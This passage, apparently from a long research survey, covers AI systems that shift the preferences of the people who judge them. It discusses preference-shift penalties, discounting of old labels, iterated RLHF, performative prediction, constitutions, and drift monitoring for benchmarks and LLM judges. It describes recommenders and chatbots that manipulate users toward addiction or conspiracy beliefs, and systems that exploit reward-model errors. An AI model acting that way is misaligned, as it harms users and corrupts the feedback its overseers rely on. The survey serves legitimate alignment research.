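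Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that Parfit is partly right about our intuitions on this question, and that future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions. For example, a 25-year-old who doesn't care about pensions may still have a reason to save.

If future selves do count, a developer needs a way to weigh them against the present one. Adding up approval over time assumes that a later gain can make up for an earlier loss. Parfit (1986), in *Comments*, questions this, holding that compensation between moments of one life is as problematic as compensation between different people. In Bob's case, the believer gains 900 points and ordinary Bob loses 100. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves. Carroll and colleagues think this is progress, but they ask how to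 set the weights and note that changing them at every decision could produce inconsistent plans.

### Shorter horizons

A system that plans only two steps ahead would leave ordinary Bob alone. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a short-sighted system cannot learn them. Others lower approval at first and make up the loss only later. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple process with two states of mind and an irreversible change between them. They prove that if the system can get higher average approval after the change than it ever could without it, maximising approval as given will favour the change over a long enough horizon.

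A system that looks only one step ahead also keeps serving clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust users lose after they click. Avoiding clickbait was part of why YouTube explored longer horizons. But lengthening the horizon to remove this kind of influence might introduce another, because the system could discover how to make its users addicted.

A developer may not know how far ahead a system is effectively planning. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by the watch time it predicted for the session. Each choice looked short-sighted, but the system had learned to make these predictions from sessions that earlier versions had shaped. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system can amount to a standard reinforcement learning method that converges on the best long-term strategy, if its predictions are accurate and its environment is stable. The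 same could happen with a chatbot that a company keeps retraining on how long people use it.

### Penalising departures from the unaided course

Another approach is to let the system plan ahead but penalise it for moving people's preferences away from where they would have gone anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. They represented a user's preferences and each item of content as lists of numbers, *u* and *x*, whose product *u*·*x* gives the item's value to that user. The recommender maximised the expected total of

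*u*_now·*x* + ν₁ *u*_start·*x* + ν₂ *u*_random·*x*

The first term is ordinary engagement. The second values the same item by the preferences the user started with, and the third by those the user would have developed with a feed of random content, which stands in for having no recommender. The researchers weighted the three terms equally.

| Recommender | Engagement as given | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
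|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender drove users' preferences into one small region and gave them content that they would originally have found worthless. With the penalty, it served content that scored well by all three standards, but engagement fell by 30 percent. The higher scores in the last two columns are unsurprising, since the training rewarded them directly. The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would benefit the recommender, because users chose more predictably in some regions than in others. The results show that the penalty can work when there is an incentive to shift preferences, but they don't show how strong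 that incentive is with real people.

The hardest part is knowing how people's preferences would have changed on their own. A random feed also influences people. In the simulation, it shifted users' preferences in roughly the opposite direction to the recommenders. Ideally, the baseline would be a person who could see all available content and had full control over how their preferences developed, but nobody can collect data from such a person.

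The meaning of "unaided" is even less clear for a chatbot. Without the chatbot, a user might have asked a friend, a search engine or a rival chatbot, and the measured influence of the same answers would differ in each case. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how people's states of mind would have evolved if the AI had taken no action. They acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice and that treating ordinary news as inaction for the feed was a somewhat arbitrary choice.

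After choosing a baseline, a developer still has to estimate it, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. A randomised trial can estimate the average difference between users and a control group, but not what a particular user would have come to think without the system.

The alternative is to predict from past data how preferences would change unaided, as the 2022 researchers did with a model of users' preference changes. A recommender trained with this model did almost as well as one trained with the true simulated users, scoring 15.52 across the three measures compared with 16.05. But the model overestimated the manipulative recommender's values in the last two columns, giving 1.28 and 2.05 when they were really −0.08 and −1.09. Its estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a company that used them to enforce a limit on acceptable influence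 could have approved a harmful system.

Even a perfectly known unaided course may not be worth protecting. Someone who is becoming addicted to gambling may need an assistant that interferes.

### Endorsement on reflection

A developer could also ask which judgment people would endorse after thinking it over. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates two cases. If people are only learning about desires they already had, the system can aim at a single target, which is what they would want once better informed. If their values really change, more information will not reveal a single target, and someone has to say which kinds of change are legitimate.

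Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond directly to Carroll and colleagues, arguing that ParetoUD is so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing, and that influence on people's preferences is normal and unavoidable. They propose a system that improves people's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change those people. One limit is that the person, looking back at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.

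By itself, this limit has the weakness of final reward, because Bob the believer looks back with pleasure. Kanwal and Tran therefore add others. The system should not increase people's factual errors, which would rule out the conspiracy theories if they are false. It should avoid setting people's immediate wants against their deeper values, and it should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. They also cap how far preferences may move from a baseline:

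Δ_t = distance between average preferences at time *t* with the system and under the baseline

Δ_t ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ_t ≤ *B* overall

This again raises the problem of choosing a baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that it should depend on the setting, so a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing course involves addiction or discrimination. Because the formula compares averages, it could also miss a system that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the values of δ and *B*, how to measure distance, or when to ask for the final verdict, and they have not tested the proposal. They present these choices as value judgments that developers should state openly. Stating them is better than hiding them in a training method, but developers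 still have to make the same choices.

### Stable judgments without authority

If the AI influences Bob at all ten steps, he rates the first step −100 and each of the next nine 100. A developer who began collecting ratings at the second step would see perfectly consistent scores, far higher than the 10 points ordinary Bob gives for being left alone. Ordinary Bob and influenced Bob both have perfect test-retest reliability, so reliability cannot show which Bob's preferences the system should serve.

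The system may also be what keeps people's judgments stable. If a therapy chatbot always steers a user back to their first opinions, their judgments will drift little. But people often use a tutor or a therapist because they want their judgments to change. If a language student gives the same essay the same mark before and after a year's course, the course may have taught them too little.

Stability does help a developer predict whether people will still like a system next year. But whether the system ought to satisfy their judgment depends on how they came to hold it, which the developer can rarely tell from a log of ratings. The developer could learn more by telling people how the system had influenced them and then asking for their judgment again. Some would withdraw their approval, but others, like Alice with her burgers, might still approve, and the developer would have to choose between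 what they want now and what they wanted before.

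## Training on recent and renewed judgments

A developer who decides to follow people's current judgments still has a dataset of mostly old ones. The developer can give recent judgments more weight in training, or collect new judgments of the current system's outputs and train again. Both methods update the reference, but they solve different problems, and neither works well if the system is changing what people think.

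### Giving recent judgments more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which rewards can change over time:

P(A preferred to B at time *t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A(*t*) − r_B(*t*))))

The developer wants the rewards at the present time, *T*, but all of the comparisons come from earlier periods. Ordinary training counts every recorded choice equally. Son and colleagues multiply each choice's contribution by a power of a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1:

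loss = −Σ γ^(*T* − *t* − 1) log P(recorded choice, given the rewards at *T*)

A choice from the latest period has a weight of 1, and the weight is multiplied by γ for each period further back. NS-DPO applies this weighted loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. An answer's reward then measures how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was.

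A lower γ makes the data fresher but leaves less of it.

| Discount factor γ | Total weight, in full periods of data | Average age of the weighted data, in periods | Age at which a choice counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 69 |

Suppose a company collects 5,000 comparisons a week and sets γ to 0.95. After two years it has 520,000 comparisons, but their total weight is only about 100,000, or 20 weeks' worth, and will never rise much above that.

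Son and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one for current preferences. The limit accounts for noise in a finite dataset and for error from learning on outdated choices. It grows with the square root of the total drift, so quadrupling the drift doubles it. Halving the limit takes sixteen times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many in standard results without drift. The proof covers a simple class of models and assumes that the developer knows an upper bound on the total drift. In practice, the developer would have to estimate the drift, for example by having people judge unchanged items again.

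The best discount in the theory is 1 − √(*B*/(*dT*)), where *B* is the bound on drift, *d* is the number of features that determine the reward and *T* is the number of periods. For the researchers' small synthetic test, this is about 0.94. The exact value mattered little in that test, since accuracy stayed above 80 percent for any discount between 0.5 and 0.97.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 periods. Reward models, rather than people, chose the preferred answers, and the researchers simulated drift by switching from one reward model to another partway through. When the switch came after period 80, old labels outnumbered new ones by four to one. Multiplying each label's weight by 0.95 for every period of age raises the new labels' share of the total weight from 20 to about 65 percent.

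Discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and the two reward models disagreed about nearly every pair. When they disagreed about 70 percent of pairs or fewer, discounting made little difference. In another test, the labels moved gradually from Americans' answers to survey questions towards those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Training with discounting reached more than 60 percent accuracy, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary training. These opinions came from real people, but no individual had changed their mind, and the researchers kept only answers on which the two countries clearly differed. Adding the date to each request, so that the model could learn the trend, hardly helped.

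The experiments show that discounting works when preferences have changed a great deal, but not that it would help with the milder changes measured in people so far. All of the simulated drift also reordered preferences. If people have only become stricter, the order is unchanged and a developer gains nothing by discounting old comparisons.

Discounting older judgments also favours people's current views, however they came to hold them. If a user has recently started to believe conspiracy theories, a system trained on discounted data will fit those beliefs sooner than one trained on undiscounted data. Son and colleagues compare their method to two of the notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues describe. It resembles privileged reward because it treats present judgments as correct, and initial reward because future users will get a model fitted to past judgments.

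### The price of discarding old judgments

A cruder approach is to throw old labels away. This may cost less than it seems, because the attainable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons when data are the limiting factor. If that law holds exactly, a developer who keeps only the newest 100,000 of a million comparisons retains this share of the attainable gain:

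√(log 100,000 / log 1,000,000) = √(11.5 / 13.8) = 0.91

Discarding 90 percent of the labels would therefore lower the gain by only about 9 percent. This calculation assumes that the law holds for human labels and for datasets larger than the 300,000 machine-labelled comparisons that Aouad and colleagues tested. It also omits a constant in their fitted curves that could make the true loss larger or smaller. The loss would be larger if few of the comparisons were relevant to a given request. If one answer in a hundred is relevant, their formula for the ceiling gives a loss of about 12 percent.

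For comparison, drift removed a tenth of the gain in the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 answers, where the correlation between old and current judgments was 0.9. This rough arithmetic suggests that discarding the old labels works about as well as keeping them when the correlation, corrected for noise, is about 0.9. The small, recent dataset is better if people's priorities have changed enough to push the correlation below that level, but at higher correlations the developer should keep all the labels.

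Recent labels may also differ from old ones because different people supplied them. If a product has spread from programmers to schoolchildren, a developer who keeps only the newest labels will lose much of what it knew about programmers, even though the programmers' judgments haven't changed.

### Collecting judgments of new outputs

Even if people's preferences never change, a reward model can become outdated because the system trained against it starts to produce answers unlike any that people compared. *Iterated RLHF* deals with this by repeatedly collecting people's comparisons of the current system's outputs, retraining the reward model with them, and training the system against the updated reward model.

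Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. After one round, systems far from their starting point (a KL divergence above about 200) had negative gold rewards. After four rounds, the gold reward stayed positive even at that distance, provided that each round restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

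Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was also much safer than continuing from the previous round's version, because models that had over-optimised early often failed to recover.

The gold reward was the same in every round, so no label went out of date, and the first of these findings therefore doesn't contradict the case for discarding old labels. The experiment shows that new labels can largely correct a reward model's mistakes about new kinds of answers, but it doesn't test what happens when the judges' preferences change. With real people, a new round of labels would reflect both the new outputs and any change in preferences, and a developer would need to have people judge some old outputs again to separate the two effects.

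New labels may not always correct the mistakes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop in which the reward model learns only from the current system's outputs. They show that the system can shift the next round of training data by exploiting the reward model's errors, which reinforces those errors. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Wolf and colleagues kept the earlier labels, which may be one reason they saw steady improvement instead.

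Gauthier and colleagues propose making the system account for its effect on the next reward model. In their theory, such a system would avoid overrated answers, because new labels on those answers would lower its later scores. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this method produced better answers than the standard loop. But their analysis assumes that true quality is fixed. If people's judgments can also change, a system that plans for its future scores has an incentive to change those judgments. Carroll and colleagues identified this problem with long horizons.

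### When deployment changes the judgments

A developer who retrains a model to catch up with a change assumes that the change happened independently of the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies cases where the model's predictions cause the change, and calls such predictions *performative*. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

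Their example of a biased coin can be adapted to chatbots. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer long answers to short ones before a company releases its system. The company predicts this share and makes its answers longer to match, and people get used to them. For every percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50, the true share rises by 0.2 points:

true share = 70% + 0.2 × (predicted share − 50%)

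The company then measures people's preferences again and retrains.

| Round | Predicted share preferring long answers | True share after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Eventually | 75% | 75% |

The prediction is exactly right at 75 percent, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this a *performatively stable* point. The company would see a well-calibrated model and steady preferences, but its own system created five percentage points of the demand for long answers.

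They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < *c*/β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, *c* measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. In the example, *c* and β are equal and ε is 0.2, so the condition holds and each round closes 80 percent of the remaining gap. If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose everyone wants short answers whenever the system mostly writes long ones, and long answers whenever it mostly writes short ones. The company will then switch back and forth forever, each time responding correctly to the latest data.

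A stable point is also not necessarily a good one, even by the company's own measure. In the example, the predictions have an average squared error of 0.1875 at the stable point. If the company predicted 83.3 percent instead, the true share would rise to only 76.7 percent, yet the error would fall to 0.1833, because people with more uniform tastes are easier to predict. In this theory, the optimum is the model with the lowest error after people have reacted to it. That model may achieve its low error partly by making people more predictable, which few of them would consider an improvement.

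The stable point can even be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) give a simple example in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. With one choice of numbers, each retraining multiplies the model's single parameter θ by 0.75, so θ converges to zero. But the loss after people react is −θ²/4, which is highest at zero. Every round of retraining therefore makes the result worse, even though the model always fits the latest data as well as possible. Miller et al. compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated back and can't tell whether those ideas make sense outside it.

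These theorems describe language models only loosely. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in a reward model can produce a very different system after optimisation, so iterated RLHF generally violates the condition on ε. The loss of a large neural network also lacks the simple bowl shape that the proof requires. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any assumption fails. The basic framework also assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data. That assumption fails when people tire of a chatbot's warmth over a month, as they did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

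### Old data as a counterweight

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model people's preferences explicitly. In each round, simulated users pick the outputs they like, the system trains on those picks, and the users' preferences move slightly towards what the system now produces. If the system trains on nothing else, an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually displaces all others. In a test with ten kinds of image, when users began with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10 to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. When users began with a preference for cats, cat images became dominant instead.

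Mixing in a fixed set of real images prevented this. When these images made up 90 percent of the training data, all ten kinds stayed near their original shares, whichever kind the users had preferred at first. The researchers also prove that enough fixed data leads to a single outcome, but with this experiment's settings, the proof applies only if users picked fewer than one in ten billion of the training images. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the proof is that a practical amount of fixed data can work, though only for simulated users whose preferences follow a formula.

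Whether a developer should discount old judgments depends on why people's preferences are changing. If preferences are changing independently of the system, old judgments keep it from matching them, and the developer should reduce their weight. If the system is causing the change, the opposite policy makes more sense, because old judgments are among the few things that limit the feedback loop between the system and people's preferences, and discounting them speeds it up. A log of dated judgments looks much the same in both cases, so the developer would need judgments from people who had not used the system to choose between the policies.

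Such people also provide a check on the system's apparent success. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a worst case in which a system's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the reverse. They find a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A company that retrains only on its current users' feedback could grow more confident in its system even as the system's predictions about everyone else become less accurate.

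### Written principles as a reference

A developer can also write down its standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out detailed rules with examples of good answers. In constitutional AI, a method that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles and is then trained on the revisions. In a second stage, an AI uses the principles to choose between answers, and its choices replace human labels in reinforcement learning.

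Written principles have a clear advantage over a collection of ratings because they don't change unless someone edits them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* notes that written principles make the values behind a system easier to audit and revise. If the developer numbers each version, it can apply the old and new texts to the same thousand answers and see which verdicts change. This separates a deliberate change of policy from drift, provided the same AI model applies both versions, since updating the model can change verdicts even when the text stays the same.

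Written principles still need interpreting. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that many constitutional principles are vague and that some conflict. For example, an instruction to choose the answer that is "less risky for humanity in the long run" can clash with one to respect people's independence. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares how twelve leading models behave when principles conflict, and finds contradictions and ambiguities in existing specifications. It also cites earlier work showing that human and AI annotators keep considerable discretion even with a detailed specification.

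More detailed rules reduce this discretion but go out of date sooner. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment by the constitutional AI team in which a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, worked surprisingly well. A model trained on it detected harm better than one trained with human feedback, though specific principles gave more control over particular behaviours. A general principle rarely needs rewriting, but it leaves nearly everything to the interpreter, whose reading may have come from older human judgments in the training data.

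*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that even an unchanged principle can stop protecting what it was meant to protect, because the use of AI changes what words like "helpful" and "harm" mean in practice. Correcting a student's essay may have seemed plainly helpful when few students had a chatbot, and less so once most of them did. New human ratings might reveal such a change, which a fixed text would hide.

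People therefore have to keep checking how the principles work on real cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to make this manageable. Models from several companies apply the principles to real conversations, and their disagreements show which clauses are unclear. An AI then drafts a correction, which a person accepts, rejects or redirects. The method finds ambiguity efficiently, but it could miss a change in public opinion, because models trained on similar old data might all agree on an outdated reading.

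Frequent revision brings back the original problem. The developers in Shankar and colleagues' study kept changing their criteria as they saw new outputs, and the editors of a constitution could do the same. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes revising the text with public participation, warns that an overly fluid constitution loses its function. It also asks who should have custody of the text. People consulted after years of using the system may propose amendments that already reflect its influence.

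## How benchmarks can detect and correct for changing judges

Knowing how far people's judgments have moved helps a developer discount old ratings or rewrite a constitution. A benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, can measure this movement if its organisers keep some items unchanged and have people judge them again. Organisers of school tests have faced a similar problem for decades, because they want to compare pupils across years while lessons and tests keep changing.

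The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since around 1970. Its 1985–86 results suggested that 9- and 17-year-olds had become much worse at reading while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) examined this odd pattern. Education Week (1988) reported that the US Education Department planned to fund studies of how the test was administered, to avoid another such anomaly. Beaton later coined the maxim "When measuring change, do not change the measure", which the National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) calls a guiding rule for NAEP.

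The people who judge AI systems are part of the measure, and nobody can keep them from changing. Organisers can only keep some of the test items fixed and record how the verdicts on them change.

### A drift-aware evaluation, step by step

1. Choose the anchors. The organisers save a few hundred requests together with their answers. The answers should range from poor to excellent and differ in length, tone and subject. Some should contain known errors, because, as Chen and colleagues suggest, these can show why people have become stricter. If people are checking more closely, they will mainly reject more of the flawed answers. If they expect more, they will reject more of the sound ones too.
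2. Have people judge the anchors again in every period, mixed in with new items and unmarked. The instructions and page layout should stay the same. Chen and colleagues also recommend asking two separate questions about every pair: which answer is better, and whether each is acceptable.
3. Measure test-retest reliability by having some judges repeat some items within a few days. This shows how much people disagree with themselves when there has been little time for drift.
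4. Estimate the period effect, which is the average change in verdicts on the anchors, and give its margin of error.
5. Publish two scores for each system. The current score is what judges gave it, and the fixed-standard score is what remains after subtracting the period effect.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* gives a similar list for AI systems that propose research ideas, including repeated items, reliability figures and several rounds of judging. Such reporting is already routine in school testing. Markers for TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, rescore pupils' answers from the previous round. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* gives the results for each country. In mathematics for nine- and ten-year-olds, the old and new marks matched exactly 97 percent of the time on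 average. People judging chatbot answers will agree with earlier verdicts far less often, which is a reason to publish their rate of agreement.

### Subtracting the period effect

Suppose people reject 15 percent of the anchors in the first period and 22 percent in the second. Over the same time, the share of a product's answers they reject rises from 15 to 20 percent.

| | First period | Second period | Change |
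|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors rejected | 15% | 22% | +7 |
| Product's answers rejected (current score) | 15% | 20% | +5 |
| Product's answers by the first period's standard | 15% | 13% | −2 |

The anchors did not change, so the organisers attribute the 7-point rise in their rejection rate to the judges. Subtracting those 7 points from the product's current rejection rate of 20 percent gives 13 percent, the rate it would have had by the first period's standard, which is 2 points better than before. This subtraction is called *re-anchoring*. Users are still less satisfied than they were, as the uncorrected rate of 20 percent shows.

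The improvement could also be due to chance. If each of the four percentages comes from 2,000 independent votes, the margin of error on the 2-point gain is about 3.4 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 5,600 votes for each percentage.

In the threshold model with normally distributed quality, stricter judges raise some systems' rejection rates by more points than others, so simple subtraction, which assumes an equal rise for all, is inexact. A shift that raises one system's rejection rate from 15 to 22 percent would raise an excellent system's from 2 to about 4 percent and a weak system's from 40 to 50 percent. Organisers can avoid this problem by choosing anchors that people reject about as often as the product, or by subtracting the shift on the underlying quality scale. Here the second method gives 13.4 percent instead of 13. The problem also seems to have been minor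 on Chatbot Arena, where rejections rose by 1.6 to 1.8 points a month for weak, middling and strong pairs of models.

A more serious risk is that judges' standards change more for some kinds of answer than for others. Suppose people have grown tired of long answers, most of the anchors are long, and the product writes short ones. If rejections of the short anchors rose by only 2 points, the 5-point rise in the product's rejections means that it got 3 points worse rather than 2 points better. Organisers can check for this by estimating the period effect separately for different kinds of anchor.

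The organisers should also check whether people still rank the anchors in the same order. Suppose the anchors' scores from two different years have a correlation of 0.81, and scores collected a few days apart have a correlation of 0.90. Dividing the first by the second gives a correlation of 0.90 after allowing for noise, so some reordering has taken place. Subtracting the same amount from every score can't correct for that. The organisers would have to publish an old and a new ranking, and say which kinds of answer had gained or lost.

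### The correction on Chatbot Arena

Chen and colleagues tested re-anchoring on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes in "both are bad" votes using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. Afterwards, three still did and one showed a significant fall.

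This is good evidence that most of the drift was shared across models, because no model's own votes went into its correction. The remaining 0.19 points a month would add up to more than 2 points in a year, and for a few models the correction was clearly too small or too large. The test doesn't show that the judges caused the drift, because the subtraction would also have removed the effect of requests becoming harder for every model.

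Frozen models have this weakness because they keep answering new requests, and a company can change how it runs them. Chen and colleagues therefore describe fixed request-answer pairs as a stricter anchor. If people reject the same saved answer more often than they did a year ago, the cause can't be harder requests or a change in how the company runs the model.

Organisers can learn more by using both saved answers and frozen models. Suppose rejections rise by 4 points for saved answers and by 7 points for frozen models. Changes in the judges probably account for about 4 of the 7 points, and changes in the requests or in how companies run the models for the other 3. With frozen models alone, the organisers might have attributed all 7 to the judges.

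Saved answers can still score lower when judged alongside better ones, as the same voices did in the speech experiments. As AI systems improve, the anchors will be judged alongside better answers. To measure the effect, a small separate group of judges could score the anchors only alongside items from the original period. The difference between this group's scores and the main group's would show how much the newer answers had lowered the anchors' scores.

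### Automated judges

Many companies now use a language model to judge most of their systems' answers, because human judges are slow and expensive. The judging model can change too. If its provider updates it or someone rewords its instructions, a product's scores may fall even though the product hasn't changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor that distinguishes changes in a product from changes in the model judging it. Before monitoring starts, people label a set of anchor items, and these labels stay fixed. The judging model scores a randomly chosen anchor after every fifth ordinary item. Changes to the product can't affect these scores, because the anchors contain none of its new answers. If the gap between the model's scores and the human labels shifts, the judging model must have changed.

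Continuous monitoring makes false alarms likely. Li describes the usual practice as running an ordinary significance test on recent scores each time a new score arrives. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one grows over hundreds of tests. In Li's main dataset, this practice raised an alarm in 75 percent of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li instead uses a *sequential test*, which allows for constant checking. It works like a gambler who bets that the judging model has become stricter. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and each anchor score multiplies it by

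1 + λ × (usual gap − new gap)

where λ is the size of the bet and the gap is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the judging model has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that fair bets *ever* turn one unit into 100 is at most 1 in 100. Li's judging model scored five qualities, such as correctness and coherence, with one bet on greater strictness and one on greater leniency for each. Raising the alarm when any of the ten bets reaches 100 therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm to 10 percent at most, however long the monitoring lasts.

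Suppose the usual gap is 0.50 and a stricter judging model always produces a gap of 0.45. With λ = 1, the money grows by 5 percent at each anchor and passes 100 after 95 anchors, or about 475 ordinary items. Real scores vary, so the time to an alarm will too.

A second sequential test checks for a decline in the product's scores. The monitor attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the product alarm within a set number of items. Li tested this on two real changes to a judging model, inserted into streams of items from existing datasets. When a newer version replaced the old one, the monitor identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, and missed the change in the other ten. When Li gave the model stricter instructions, with that limit set at 300 items, the attribution was correct in 110 of 120 runs on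 chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the anchors have to reveal the change in the judge quickly. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth item, the monitor never reported a simulated drop in the judge's scores on chatbot answers as a decline in the product. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth item, it did so in 48 of 60 runs. The version with 200 anchors cost about 64 percent as much as having the strong judging model score everything, and it still missed 17 of 60 real declines in the product. If the judge and the product change together, the monitor reports only the change in the judge.

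Teams can also take simpler precautions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rescoring a fixed audit set whenever the judging model's version or settings change, and at regular intervals, such as every quarter. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) labels every score with the policy version in force at the time, so that analysts can later separate the effect of a rewritten rule from that of a changed judge.

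### When people change and their labels do not

Fixed human labels can't show that people's standards have changed. Suppose people become stricter next year and the judging model stays the same. Its scores still match last year's labels, so Li's monitor raises no alarm even though the model no longer judges as people do. If the company then updates the model to match the new standard, the monitor raises an alarm. Li acknowledges this limit and recommends having people relabel the anchors from time to time.

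With new labels, the organisers can make three comparisons, allowing for ordinary noise in each.

| What changed | Judging model and old labels | New labels and old labels | Judging model and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Only the judging model | Differ | Agree | Differ |
| Only the people | Agree | Differ | Differ |
| Both, in the same way | Differ | Differ | Agree |

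An automated judge can also come to agree less with people because the cases have changed, even if the judge and the people haven't. *PromptOps* (2026) describes this problem. A model that judges short factual answers well may misjudge long medical ones, and a fixed set of short answers won't reveal it. In the experiments, repeatedly revising the judging model's instructions could restore its performance. To notice the problem, a company needs people to label new cases as well as old ones.

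*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks its judging models against human reviewers. An AI system writes short explanations of why a viewer might enjoy a title, and the judging models accept or reject hundreds of thousands of them a week. Each week, people review about 300, in fixed proportions of those that passed immediately, passed after revision or failed, with extra attention to new titles. At least three people review each sampled explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Netflix raises an alert if a judging model scores more than two standard deviations below the average reviewer on any measure of agreement with the majority.

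This limit depends on how much the reviewers differ. If three reviewers agree with the majority 94, 92 and 87 percent of the time, the judging model must reach about 84 percent. If they agree with it 92, 91 and 90 percent of the time, their average is the same but the model must reach 89 percent. Kong and colleagues intended the limit to vary this way, because people disagree more in a week of difficult cases. But one careless reviewer also lowers the limit, and a standard deviation based on three people is a rough estimate.

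No alert occurred in the five-week test, so the company has not yet had to retune a judge in response. The reviewers found faults that the agreement scores did not reveal. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. When such a fault recurs, experts rewrite the guidelines for both the reviewers and the judging models.

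Because the explanations are new each week, a rise in human rejections could mean stricter reviewers or worse explanations. If 30 of the 300 explanations reviewed each week were old ones, the company would have 120 repeat reviews every four weeks to help it tell these causes apart. When the guidelines change, reviewers could also judge some old explanations under both versions.

### Renewing the questions

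Benchmark organisers have good reasons to replace their questions. Published questions can leak into training data, so a model can score well from memory. Benchmarks also *saturate*, meaning the best models score so similarly that the test no longer separates them.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and classified 29 as highly saturated. They took the gap between the first and fifth models' scores and divided it by its standard error to get *R*. The saturation index is

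exp(−*R*²)

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. To keep a few huge tests from dominating, they calculated the standard error as if a test with *n* questions had only √*n*. If the first model scores 92 percent and the fifth 90 percent on 10,000 questions, the index is 0.78, which counts as high. With the real number of questions, it would be practically zero.

The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their order barely changed. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks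 regularly, rotating hidden subsets and setting rules in advance for retiring a benchmark.

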